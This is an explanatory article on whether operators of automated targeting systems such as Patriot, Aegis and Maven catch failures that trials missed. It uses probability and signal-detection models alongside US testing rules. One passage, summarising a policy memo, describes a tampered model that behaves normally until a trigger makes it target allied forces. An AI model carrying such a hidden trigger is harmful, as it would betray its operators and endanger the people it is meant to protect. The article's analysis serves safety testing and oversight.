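# How well operators of automated targeting systems catch failures that testing did not show

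## Operators, targeting systems and failures that testing did not show

An automated targeting system helps find, identify and attack targets. Some of these systems are weapons that can fire on their own, while others are software that proposes targets and leaves the attack to people. Armed forces rely on an operator, a person who supervises the system or decides on its recommendations, to stop either kind when it errs. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a political declaration on military AI that urges states to train the people who use such systems to understand what the systems can and cannot do. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024.

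Trials before a system enters service expose some of its failure modes, the different ways it can go wrong, each with its own cause and conditions. Engineers can repair a failure mode found in a trial, or trainers can warn crews about it. They can't do this for an unseen failure mode, one that no trial exposed before the system went into use, so the operator may be the last safeguard. The number of unseen failure modes that remain depends partly on test coverage, the share of the conditions met in use that the trials included. The harm they do depends partly on the detection rate, the share of a machine's errors that the operator notices in time. An unseen failure mode also tends to appear as a first failure, the first error an operator meets after a run of correct performance.

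### Weapons that classify and engage

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. A battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, and 18 countries operate the system, according to *Patriot*, a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Aegis does similar work aboard US Navy ships. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare the two in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* and find that their automatic functions are closely similar, including launching a missile without human input.

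When a Patriot radar detects something flying towards the battery, either the operator or the software must first identify it. With manual identification, the operator marks the track as friend, unknown or hostile based on its location, speed, electronic emissions and reply to IFF ("identification friend or foe", a coded radio query that friendly aircraft are equipped to answer). With automatic identification, the software assigns the identity from the same four inputs and shows the operator the result. In both cases, the crew sees the track on a display but cannot see the aircraft itself.

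*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes what happens next. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory whose work on Patriot goes back more than 35 years. At the identification stage, people can add outside information and context that the radar does not provide. They then apply the rules of engagement to judge whether the track is a valid target. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it (a person "in the loop"). In automatic mode, it fires on any track that meets set criteria unless an operator halts it (a person "on the loop"). After launch, the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

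The two modes are adjacent steps on a ten-step scale of automation that *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) adapts from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At step five, with the operator in the loop, the computer acts if the operator approves. At step six, with the operator on the loop, the computer acts unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time. In practice, if the operator does nothing, the system holds fire at step five and fires at step six. If the operator approves everything, the result is the same in both modes.

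Patriot has an automatic mode because ballistic missile engagements, as Hawley writes, are too complex and too short for a person to take part in directly. But he also calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning that they handle unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably, and says that the automatic mode gives operators few points at which to influence an engagement. The Army has since set the mode by type of target. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, its manual allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, while they typically engage ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles (which home in on radars) in automatic mode. This rule protects an aircraft only if the crew or the system has classified it as an aircraft. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets that the system had classified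 as missiles.

Aegis has its own versions of these modes, and also a function called Drop-Track, which removes tracks from the display when they meet preset criteria for false ones, such as clutter from weather. If the criteria wrongly remove a real track, the operator has no track on the display to question. The Navy compensates with human checks. Kahn and colleagues describe several qualified sailors working to identify a single track, which they can do by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Army guidance from 2002, by contrast, made automatic engagement the default for Patriot.

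### Software that proposes targets

A decision-support system finds, ranks or describes possible targets and leaves the decision to a person. The leading American example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and infers about 80,000 by 2026, an estimate that depends on Palantir's claim about how fast the user base doubles.

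A drone video might show a truck, for example. Computer-vision software detects it and draws a yellow box around it on the analyst's screen. The models attach a confidence score to each detection, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. The analyst can accept or reject the label. If the truck becomes a target, the software lists aircraft or other weapons that could strike it and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. An officer authorises the strike or passes the plan to a superior for approval, and the user then watches the effects through the same surveillance feeds. On paper, then, a person can intervene before every strike, when validating the label, choosing the weapon and giving approval.

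The operator sees less than the number of checkpoints suggests. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) cites the reporter Katrina Manson's account of an Army targeter who was sceptical at first but came to click "accept, accept, accept", with little view of why the machine had flagged each target. Manson also says that adding large language models raised Maven's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. That would mean one every 17 seconds around the clock, though many people share the work. According to CSIS, the US military used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* includes children at a girls' school in Minab among the dead of the first six days.

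During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) recounts the survivor's statement that he and the two men who died were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If the software reported only a vehicle, it was correct, but the people who had missed the vehicle still had to establish who was inside.

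### Attention, trust and their failures

The two kinds of system place different demands on an operator. An air-defence crew may wait for days and then have seconds to act, while a targeter working with Maven gets a steady stream of proposals. Automation researchers have separate terms for what goes wrong in each situation, which people tend to mix up in everyday use.

Vigilance, or sustained attention to rare events that call for action, fades fast. Hawley and colleagues cite laboratory work in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. A Patriot shift can last far longer. A US Army general, writing to Hawley's laboratory after the 2003 shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

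Complacency means monitoring a machine less than its actual reliability and the stakes warrant. Even an alert crew can be complacent. For example, operators who have watched Patriot classify tracks correctly for weeks might stop querying the system about the reasons for its classifications. They would still be paying attention, but no longer checking whether the system is right.

In automation bias, which goes a step further, the operator follows the machine's output instead of checking for themselves, and makes two kinds of error. In an omission error, the operator misses something the machine did not flag, as when an analyst overlooks a rocket launcher in a video because the software drew no yellow box around it. In a commission error, the operator acts on wrong advice, as when the analyst accepts a box that the software has drawn around a school bus and labelled a launcher. Manson's targeter,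 who clicked "accept" down the list, risked commission errors, although her account does not establish how many of the proposals he accepted were wrong.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, is rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been better. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew they say rejected correct output from Aegis before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In a 2024 study, however, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita say that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. If so, this was a misreading under stress rather than algorithm aversion.

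All of these faults are departures from calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the conditions at hand. A well-calibrated Patriot crew would let the system operate automatically against a salvo of ballistic missiles but would question its output on a lone track in a sky full of friendly jets. Hawley argues that crews have to build this trust through experience, situation by situation.

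This standard is hard to apply to failures that testing did not reveal. Operators can match their trust to a system's record, but the record contains no information about those failures. When one occurs, a crew that trusted the system exactly as far as its test results justified will look the same as a complacent crew. A missed error is therefore weak evidence of bias on its own. Judging bias also requires establishing what the operator could have known, which depends on why the trials did not reveal the failure.

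### How a failure reaches the operator unannounced

There are four routes.

1. Nobody tried the conditions. The trials left out some circumstance of real use, and the system fails in it.
2. Testers tried the conditions too few times. The failure is rare, and it did not happen to occur during the trials.
3. The failure occurred in a trial and nobody noticed it.
4. Testers noticed the failure and recorded it, and nobody told the crews.

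Only the first three produce unseen failure modes. The fourth is a failure of communication, and it serves as the contrast case.

In war, it is hard to rule out conditions in which a system was never tested. Arthur Holland Michel of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, quoted by Brookings, says that battlefield data will always vary more than the sample developers use to build and verify a system. Patriot's use in Iraq is an example of this kind of mismatch. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks. Over 30 days in Iraq, however, the batteries had nine ballistic missile engagements amid some 41,000 coalition flights. Trials built around missile salvos would miss failures caused by crowded friendly airspace. But the board blames the design and the training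 in its public summary, and does not claim there that the Army had never tested Patriot in such airspace.

The same summary explains how a failure can stay hidden because it is rare. With 41,000 flights and 60 Patriot fire units, the board estimated that there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft, so even very unlikely failures could lead to a shootdown. Multiplying the two figures gives a ceiling of about 2.5 million sightings. At that ceiling, a fault with a one-in-a-million chance per sighting would occur two or three times in the war, while a trial with 1,000 sightings would have had about one chance in a thousand of showing it.

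Failures that nobody notices during a trial leave few traces. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whom Hawley and colleagues cite, pointed out that an automatic controller can mask a fault by compensating for it, so the drift towards failure stays invisible until late. Scoring can also hide failures. If testers count only intercepts, a system that marks a friendly aircraft as hostile for a few seconds and then corrects itself still gets a full score.

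Failures that testing did show are better documented. The Defense Science Board found that the military's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment performed very poorly in Iraq. The Board did not find this surprising, because many training exercises had shown the same problem, but it was puzzled that nobody had had the will to fix it. Hawley writes that some of the same kinds of incident as in 2003 had occurred in earlier operational tests, and that the Army did not act on them. Both sources report that the Army had trained its operators to trust the system, but neither records exactly what each crew had heard about these faults.

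To an operator who was never told about it, a recorded fault is as unexpected as one that nobody had seen. Accidents caused by these recorded faults can therefore still show how well operators cope with surprise, but they are poor evidence about the limits of testing, because testing had found them. The remedies also differ. An army can brief its crews on a known fault or rehearse it in a simulator, but "unknown system faults cannot be simulated", as Hawley, Mares and Giammanco put it.

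### Errors in the algorithm and errors in the data

Failures on any of the four routes can also be sorted by whether the error is in the algorithm or the data. In an algorithm error, the software receives correct inputs but produces the wrong result. For example, Patriot's radar might measure a jet's speed and path accurately, but the classification rules might still label it a missile. In a data error, the software works as designed, but its inputs are false, missing or out of date. If a jet's IFF reply never arrives, for instance, the rules might classify the track as something other than friendly. For Maven, the equivalent would be a database that still lists a building as a barracks years after the soldiers moved out.

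Labelling mistakes seem to belong to both categories, algorithm errors and data errors. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, the campaign group Airwars' account of a fictional strike, names faulty sensor output and mislabelled data as threats to the accuracy of decision-support systems. Wrong labels in the images used to train the software become part of the algorithm before anyone uses it, while wrong labels in the feeds it reads during operations are data errors.

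A test of a targeting algorithm may leave out the data the system will rely on in the field. Testers can show a vision model thousands of images with known answers and measure how often it is right, but that score does not measure whether the data feeds in the field are accurate. According to CSIS, US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A system could pass every test of its software and still have poor test coverage because the untested conditions all involve its input data.

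Operators can catch an algorithm error more easily than an error in the data. An algorithm error is often visible on the screen. If the software labels an object "launcher" and the video shows a bus, an analyst who looks has a fair chance of noticing. When the data are wrong, looking harder at the same screen does not help, because the operator is reading the same false entry as the software. Catching the error takes a second source that does not share the fault, and crews do not always have one. The Defense Science Board found that the links between Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar planes in Iraq were so poor that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

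## What trials can reveal and what a human check adds, by calculation

Probability theory can show how much protection trials and operators each give against a rare failure. It can also show what a given number of trials can reveal and which assumptions that result depends on. Records and experiments are needed to find how often real targeting systems fail and how many errors real operators catch.

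In this example, a system has one failure mode that occurs, on average, once in 1,000 uses. An army runs 300 trials and then uses the system 5,000 times. These round figures are illustrative, not measurements.

### What 300 clean trials establish

Each trial has a 0.999 chance of passing without the failure. The chance that all 300 do so is 0.999^300, or 74%, so the army will probably not see this failure mode before the system enters service. For a 95% chance of seeing it, the army would need about 3,000 trials.

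The testers know only that nothing went wrong in 300 attempts, not that the true rate is one in 1,000. Surgeons face the same problem when a new operation has had no disasters yet. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a shortcut called the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n attempts, one can be 95% confident that its probability is at most 3/n. If the failure rate is r, the chance of n clean attempts is (1 − r)^n. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives roughly 3/n once n is above 30.

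For 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%, ten times the true rate in the example. A system that failed once in every 100 uses would pass all 300 trials about one time in 20. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major blood-vessel injury. The upper limits ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

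In 5,000 uses, the example system should fail about five times. Suppose operators catch 30% of failures, though only experiments can supply a real figure. On average, they would stop 1.5 of the five failures and miss 3.5. At the 1% bound, which the trials can't rule out, there would be about 50 failures and operators would miss 35. Even at the true failure rate, the chance that they miss at least one is 97%. To have a 95% chance of missing none, they would need to catch 99% of failures.

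Real systems probably have more than one failure mode, so a test programme that finds several can look more successful than it is. If a system had 20 failure modes, each with a rate of one in 1,000 uses, 300 trials would expose about five of them on average. After engineers fixed those five, the remaining 15 or so would together cause roughly 75 failures in 5,000 uses.

### When use differs from the trials

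The rule of three assumes that trials are independent and happen under the same mix of conditions as real use. Suppose the example failure occurs only when many friendly aircraft are overhead. Those conditions make up 10% of uses, and the system fails in 1% of them, so the overall failure rate is still one in 1,000. If the trials include crowded skies in the same proportion as real use, the chance of missing the failure stays at 74%. If the trials leave them out, the chance is 100%, even after 30,000 trials. If all 300 trials take place under crowded skies, the chance of missing the failure falls to 5%.

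A bound that allows for gaps in test coverage is much weaker than 3/n. In this example, clean trials that left out crowded skies limit the failure rate to about 1% in the other 90% of uses. They don't rule out the system failing every time in the remaining 10%. The overall bound is therefore 0.9 × 1% + 10%, or 10.9%. More trials of the same kind shrink only the first term. Engineers may have good reasons to think that the system won't fail every time in crowded skies, but those reasons come from their knowledge of the design, not from the trials.

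Trials also reveal less when they resemble one another. If the 300 trials consist of 30 scenarios run ten times each, and the software does the same thing on every repeat, the army has in effect run only 30 trials, and the bound rises from 1% to about 10%. A fault that builds up over many hours of running, as Patriot's clock error did in 1991, would never appear in trials that each began with a restart. More generally, Salako and Zhao (2022) find in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that assuming independent, identically distributed tests can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". Software can be very likely to pass extensive testing and still have an unacceptably high failure rate. Using a nuclear plant's protection system as their example, they show how to build doubt about the assumption into the calculation,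 which gives weaker bounds.

The calculation also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, 300 trials with no recorded failures support an upper bound of 2% on the failure rate, not 1%. Logs may also not record whether each failure was a false negative or a false positive. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calculates how much confidence an assessor can have in a bound on the total error rate, with separate results for assessors who have this information and those who don't.

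### How much suspicion an operator should need

The 30% detection rate above was an assumption. In signal detection theory, such a rate depends on how well the operator can tell the machine's errors from its correct outputs and how much evidence the operator demands before objecting.

We can model an operator as feeling some amount of suspicion about each output. The amounts follow a bell curve for correct outputs, and another of the same width but with a higher average for wrong ones. The operator's sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. If d′ is 0, errors look exactly like correct outputs. If it is 2, the curves are well apart but still overlap, so any threshold for objecting will let some errors through and cause some false alarms (objections to correct outputs).

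The best threshold depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs:

β = ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here p is the operator's estimate of the machine's error rate. The operator should object when the evidence is at least β times as likely to arise from a wrong output as from a correct one. The resulting detection rate is Φ(d′/2 − (ln β)/d′), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

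If d′ is 2 and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, an operator who believes the true error rate, p = 0.001, should set β at about 1 and will catch 84% of errors. If clean trials have persuaded another operator that p = 0.0001, that operator should set β at about 10 and will catch 44%. The difference comes entirely from their estimates of p, since both have the same eyesight and screen and apply the formula correctly.

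Over the 5,000 uses, with five real failures, the theory gives these results. The last column counts each miss as 1,000 false alarms.

| Operator's belief about the failure rate | Failures caught, of 5 | Correct outputs questioned | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.9 | about 2,800 | about 2,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 (the true rate) | 4.2 | about 790 | about 1,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.2 | about 80 | about 2,900 |

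The top row shows the results when a cautious army tells its operators to assume the rule-of-three bound. They catch nearly every failure but also question more than half of the system's correct outputs, and the total cost is as high as for the operators who trusted the system ten times too much. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% bounds in general may backfire when people use them in later decisions, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several such bounds. A planner who pairs a worst-case failure rate with a worst-case detection rate has prepared for a case much rarer than the one in 20 that each bound allows for.

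Three hundred clean trials were not enough on their own to show that the error rate was one in 10,000. A system with that rate would pass all 300 trials 97% of the time, but a system with a rate of one in 1,000 would still pass them 74% of the time. An operator who began with even odds between the two should be only 57% confident in the lower rate after the trials. The operator who catches 44% of errors has therefore set the threshold correctly for a belief that the trials don't support. That belief might have come from another source, such as a long clean record in service or an instructor's assurance.

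The relative harm of a miss and a false alarm matters as much as the operator's belief about the error rate. If a miss is only 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best threshold catches just 44% of errors, even for an operator who knows the true rate. If the two are equally harmful, it catches fewer than 1%. This is plausible in air defence, where questioning a correct identification may let an incoming missile through. An army that wants its operators to catch rare errors has to accept the false alarms.

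A mistaken belief about the failure rate does less harm when the operator has better evidence. An operator who believes the system fails once in 10,000 uses catches 77% of errors when d′ is 3, 44% when it is 2, and 4% when it is 1. If the software and the operator both rely on the same false database entry, d′ for that error may be close to 0, and then no threshold would let the operator reliably tell the error from a correct result.

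People only roughly follow the formula. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research suggesting that people who use an automated aid move their threshold in the direction of its advice, but by less than they should. In *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis that tested aids of 60%, 85% and 96% reliability, people came close to the best possible use only as the aid got worse, because a bad enough aid is best ignored. Adjusting too little could be useful for failures that testing did not show, because an operator who defers to the machine less than its record warrants loses some accuracy in ordinary conditions but will catch more errors where the record doesn't apply.

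### Whether it is rational to look less

A threshold matters only for the outputs an operator examines. Someone who examines two outputs in three and catches 44% of the errors in them detects about 29% of all errors, close to the figure assumed at the start. The psychologist Neville Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that calling such a failure to check "complacency" blames the operator when "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design", in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*.

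Their objection starts from the fact that attention is limited. Checking a reliable display takes time from other work, so a sensible operator checks it less often. Some failures will then happen between checks, even if the operator has divided the time perfectly. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, an investigator must show that the operator checked less often than was optimal, and that optimum is very difficult to define rigorously, according to SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site.

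Suppose that a thorough check always reveals an error, and that the burden of a check is 1/2,000 of the harm from missing an error. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, the expected harm that a check prevents is twice its burden. At one in 10,000, it is a fifth of its burden. An operator with the same values in both cases should therefore check every output if they believe the first rate and none if they believe the second.

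It isn't settled that reliability should make this much difference. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the optimal way to monitor a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. In that model, the optimum is the same however reliable the automation is. When applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. But they improved over time, which doesn't fit complacency as the cause. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, finds that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, so an investigator who works out the optimum for one screen in isolation will get the wrong answer.

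The argument is weaker for failures outside the test record, because it needs a value for p and the trials provide one only for conditions like those tested. A rational operator should also allow for the possibility that today's conditions are different. Suppose the system fails once in 10,000 uses in tested conditions. If there is a 5% chance that current conditions are untested, and the system would fail in 2% of uses there, the overall rate is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.0011, nearly all of it from the second term. At this rate, the best threshold catches 85% of errors, and checking every output is worthwhile again. The 5% and the 2% are guesses, but an operator who leaves out the second term is also guessing, because that assumes it is zero.

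Moray and Inagaki's argument works better as a defence of operators than as advice to them. A crew that has seen a clean test score but doesn't know which conditions the trials covered has no basis for estimating either number. It may monitor far too little for the system's actual reliability, through no fault of its own. A crew that knows which conditions were tested can monitor less closely in those conditions and more closely in others.

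People also draw confidence from much shorter records than 300 trials. Aerossurance describes a 2015 near miss involving track workers near Doncaster, England. They had walked back along the line without incident while trains were running, and assumed they could do the same after lunch. They all later agreed that complacency was a factor. At the 95% standard, one safe walk by itself is consistent with any risk up to 95%.

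### Why the two error rates cannot simply be multiplied

A planner might estimate how many failures get past both the machine and the operator by multiplying their error rates. In the example, the machine errs once in 1,000 uses, and an operator with the best threshold misses 16% of errors. Multiplying these gives 0.00016 failures per use, or 0.8 in 5,000 uses. This estimate is correct only if the operator misses 16% of the machine's actual errors, in the conditions that produce them. A miss rate measured on other errors, or in easier conditions, can be badly wrong.

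Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked out the problem for breast cancer screening. Software marks suspicious features on an X-ray, and a human reader then decides whether to recall the patient. Their model considers only patients who have cancer, so a failure is always a missed cancer. If the software and the reader each search the X-ray separately, then:

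P(both miss) = P(software misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance

If the same X-rays are difficult for both, the covariance is positive and the simple product underestimates how often both fail. If each tends to succeed where the other fails, the covariance is negative and the product overestimates it.

In practice the reader sees the software's marks and may be swayed by them. Strigini and colleagues therefore prefer a model that divides X-rays into classes and asks how often the reader fails after the software has failed, and how often after it has succeeded. They illustrate it with invented figures of a realistic size:

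| | Easy X-rays | Difficult X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in the trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cases in the field | 90% | 10% |
| Software misses the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses it after the software has missed it | 18% | 90% |
| Reader misses it after the software has marked it | 14% | 40% |

In the field, the software misses 10.4% of cancers and the reader misses 18.9%. Multiplying these rates suggests that both miss 2.0% of cancers, but calculating the joint failures for each class of X-ray and adding them gives 4.8%. Most of the joint failures occur on difficult X-rays, although these are only a tenth of the cases.

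The detection rate also changes with the mix of cases. With these figures, the reader catches 39% of the software's misses in the trial and 54% in the field, although neither the reader nor the software has changed. The rate is higher in the field because the trial had a larger share of difficult cases. It would be lower in the field for a weapon that an army tests in easy conditions and uses in difficult ones. If half of all cases were difficult, the same reader would catch only about 20% of the software's misses.

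Improving the machine's average performance may do little to improve how well the machine and human perform together. In the same example, cutting the software's miss rate tenfold on easy X-rays lowers the overall failure rate in the field only from 18.9% to 18.7%, because readers usually found those cancers anyway. The same cut on difficult X-rays lowers it to 17.1%.

A person and a machine can fail on the same cases even if the machine didn't mislead the person. Strigini and colleagues point out that a class of cases may contain hidden subgroups, some easy for both and some hard for both. The person will then seem to follow the software even if its output has no effect on them. An investigator who finds that operators and a targeting system failed together has the same difficulty telling automation bias from cases that were hard for both.

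Operators can miss the same things as targeting software because both rely on the same inputs. Smoke that hides a vehicle from the vision software also hides it from the analyst watching the same video. A Patriot crew identifying a track by hand uses the same four inputs as the software, so a missing IFF reply affects both. If the failure mode in the running example comes from a false input of this kind, and the crew has no other source of information, all five failures get through, rather than the 0.8 expected from an 84% detection rate. An army could have measured that rate quite accurately on errors that left some sign on the screen, but it would not apply to these five failures.

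The model is limited because people adapt. Strigini and colleagues warn that a change in how often the software fails may change how much readers rely on it, which would change the figures in the lower half of the table. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, later developed a way to estimate such effects from data on 50 professionals who had read 180 mammograms both with and without the software. They were concerned that computer aids can make decisions worse in ways that common assessment methods miss. Equations alone can't supply the table's figures for human readers, so the wider screening project, described by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, combined reliability modelling with experiments on readers and observation of the software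 in use.

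## How military targeting systems are tested in practice

To measure reliably how often crews catch a targeting system's errors, an army would have to test real crews on errors the system actually makes, in conditions like those of war. Ordinary testing only partly does this. Official rules describe in detail how armed forces check that a system works, but contain much less about checking how often its crew notices failures.

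### Who runs the trials

American weapons go through developmental and operational testing. In developmental testing, the office buying the system and the contractor building it check whether it meets its specification. US law defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for "typical military users". Each service has a separate agency for operational testing, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees this work, approves the test plans for major programmes and judges whether the tests were adequate.

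Real crews take part in testing, and a genuine fault will surprise them as much as it surprises the testers. But if testers wait for genuine faults, they will see too few of the rare ones to measure how often crews catch them.

Testers could plant errors without telling anyone in the control station, for example by making the software label a friendly aircraft as hostile, and count how often someone objects. Fifty planted errors would be enough to distinguish a crew that catches 84% from one that catches 44%. But testers can plant only errors they have thought of, and a crew that sees dozens of them in a week will start to expect them and look harder than it would in service.

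The Pentagon already runs a similar test for cyber attacks, called an adversarial assessment. A team playing the enemy attacks a system while a military unit is using it, and testers record how well the defenders detect the attack and respond. No public rule requires testers to measure how well operators catch and respond to a targeting system's mistakes in telling friend from enemy.

Trials can also show where an operator should not step in. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 jets launching from aircraft carriers. The flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and a pilot who corrects it by hand makes a crash more likely. The Navy's manual therefore tells pilots to monitor the launch closely but not to intervene. Such an instruction is safe only in conditions where the Navy knows the computer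 does better than the pilot.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on weapons that select their own targets is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It requires realistic developmental and operational testing, including against enemies who adapt, however the military acquires the weapon. The testing must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", which is the directive's closest reference to unseen failure modes.

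If a weapon uses AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new data. If the weapon needs approval from senior officials, those officials must check that it can be reprogrammed fast enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered in later operations. The drafters evidently expected some failures to appear for the first time in use. They also required the services to retest software after changes and to monitor whether a new operating environment makes more trials necessary.

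The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not specify how much testing is enough. The 2012 version required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons would function as anticipated. The 2023 version requires testing and training to "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, calls a softer requirement. The new wording is arguably more accurate, since no number of successful trials can rule out a failure, but the directive gives no figure for sufficient confidence. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and leaves officials to set the thresholds.

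The directive requires the services to certify that operators have learned the system's capabilities and the procedures for using it. The services must also review the training periodically, so that operators understand the limits of the system's autonomy in realistic conditions. For weapons that need senior approval, officials must verify before fielding that the training and the interface "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment. A trial with planted errors would be a good demonstration, but the directive doesn't require one, so a service could comply without measuring how often operators catch errors.

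Some autonomous weapons are exempt from senior approval, including supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. This exemption covers much of what Patriot and Aegis do in their automatic modes. Exempt weapons must still go through testing. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need.

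Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly officials apply the review. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2019 that it knew of no weapon that had gone through it (cited in Human Rights Watch, 2023). A Pentagon official asked about this in January 2023 declined to comment on individual systems.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, and the requirements described here are those of the 2023 text. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, a legal summary, warns that the update could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare. NSPM-11 also requires national security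 agencies to test their AI systems for security and reliability.

### Software outside the directive

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that this leaves out software that now shapes decisions to kill. In their view, policymakers have paid little attention to this software because they assume that whoever makes the final decision exercises independent judgment. But the software has already selected and ranked the targets that person sees and estimated the civilian harm, and there may be no time to check any of it.

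The directive's definitions support their case. A "semi-autonomous weapon system" includes one that uses autonomy to point out possible targets to an operator or to rank selected targets. The directive can therefore cover a function when it is part of a weapon but not when the same function runs on a computer at headquarters.

Some of the failure modes that Rosen and Anderson-Samways list would be hard to find in any trial. An enemy might tamper with a model so that it behaves normally until a particular condition triggers it to, for example, target allied forces. Longer testing won't help if the trigger never occurs in the tests. A model rewarded in training for following existing doctrine might do badly against an enemy who fights in irregular ways. These failures have appeared in experiments with advanced AI models, and the memo presents them as plausible in military use, not as having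 already happened there.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision-support systems, fund more testing, set standards for buying these systems and train operators in how they fail. They also want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage. At the 5,000 targets a day that the reporter Katrina Manson attributes to Maven, a ten-minute review at just one stage would take 833 hours of work a day, or about 104 people on eight-hour shifts. Without enough reviewers, an army would have to propose fewer targets or review each one more quickly.

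American doctrine may be moving towards less human review. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envision systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, which would put operators "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

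British rules have a wider scope. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) refers readers to JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that covers AI across defence, not only in weapons. It would apply to a British system like Maven, which closes the gap Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe. However, a rule can cover decision-support software without requiring anyone to test whether operators catch its errors.

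### Machines away from their test conditions

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experiment with target-recognition software, according to Defense One. Developers had trained the software on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at a slanting angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The software was correct about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

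An analyst who trusted that confidence score would expect one output in ten to be wrong, but about three in four would be. The score would be worse than useless as a warning, because the analyst would be less likely to check the outputs that most needed it. Simpson gave few details, so the 25% is best read as an illustration. The experiment also shows the value of good test coverage, since the Air Force found the problem before the software was used in war because somebody changed the angle in a test.

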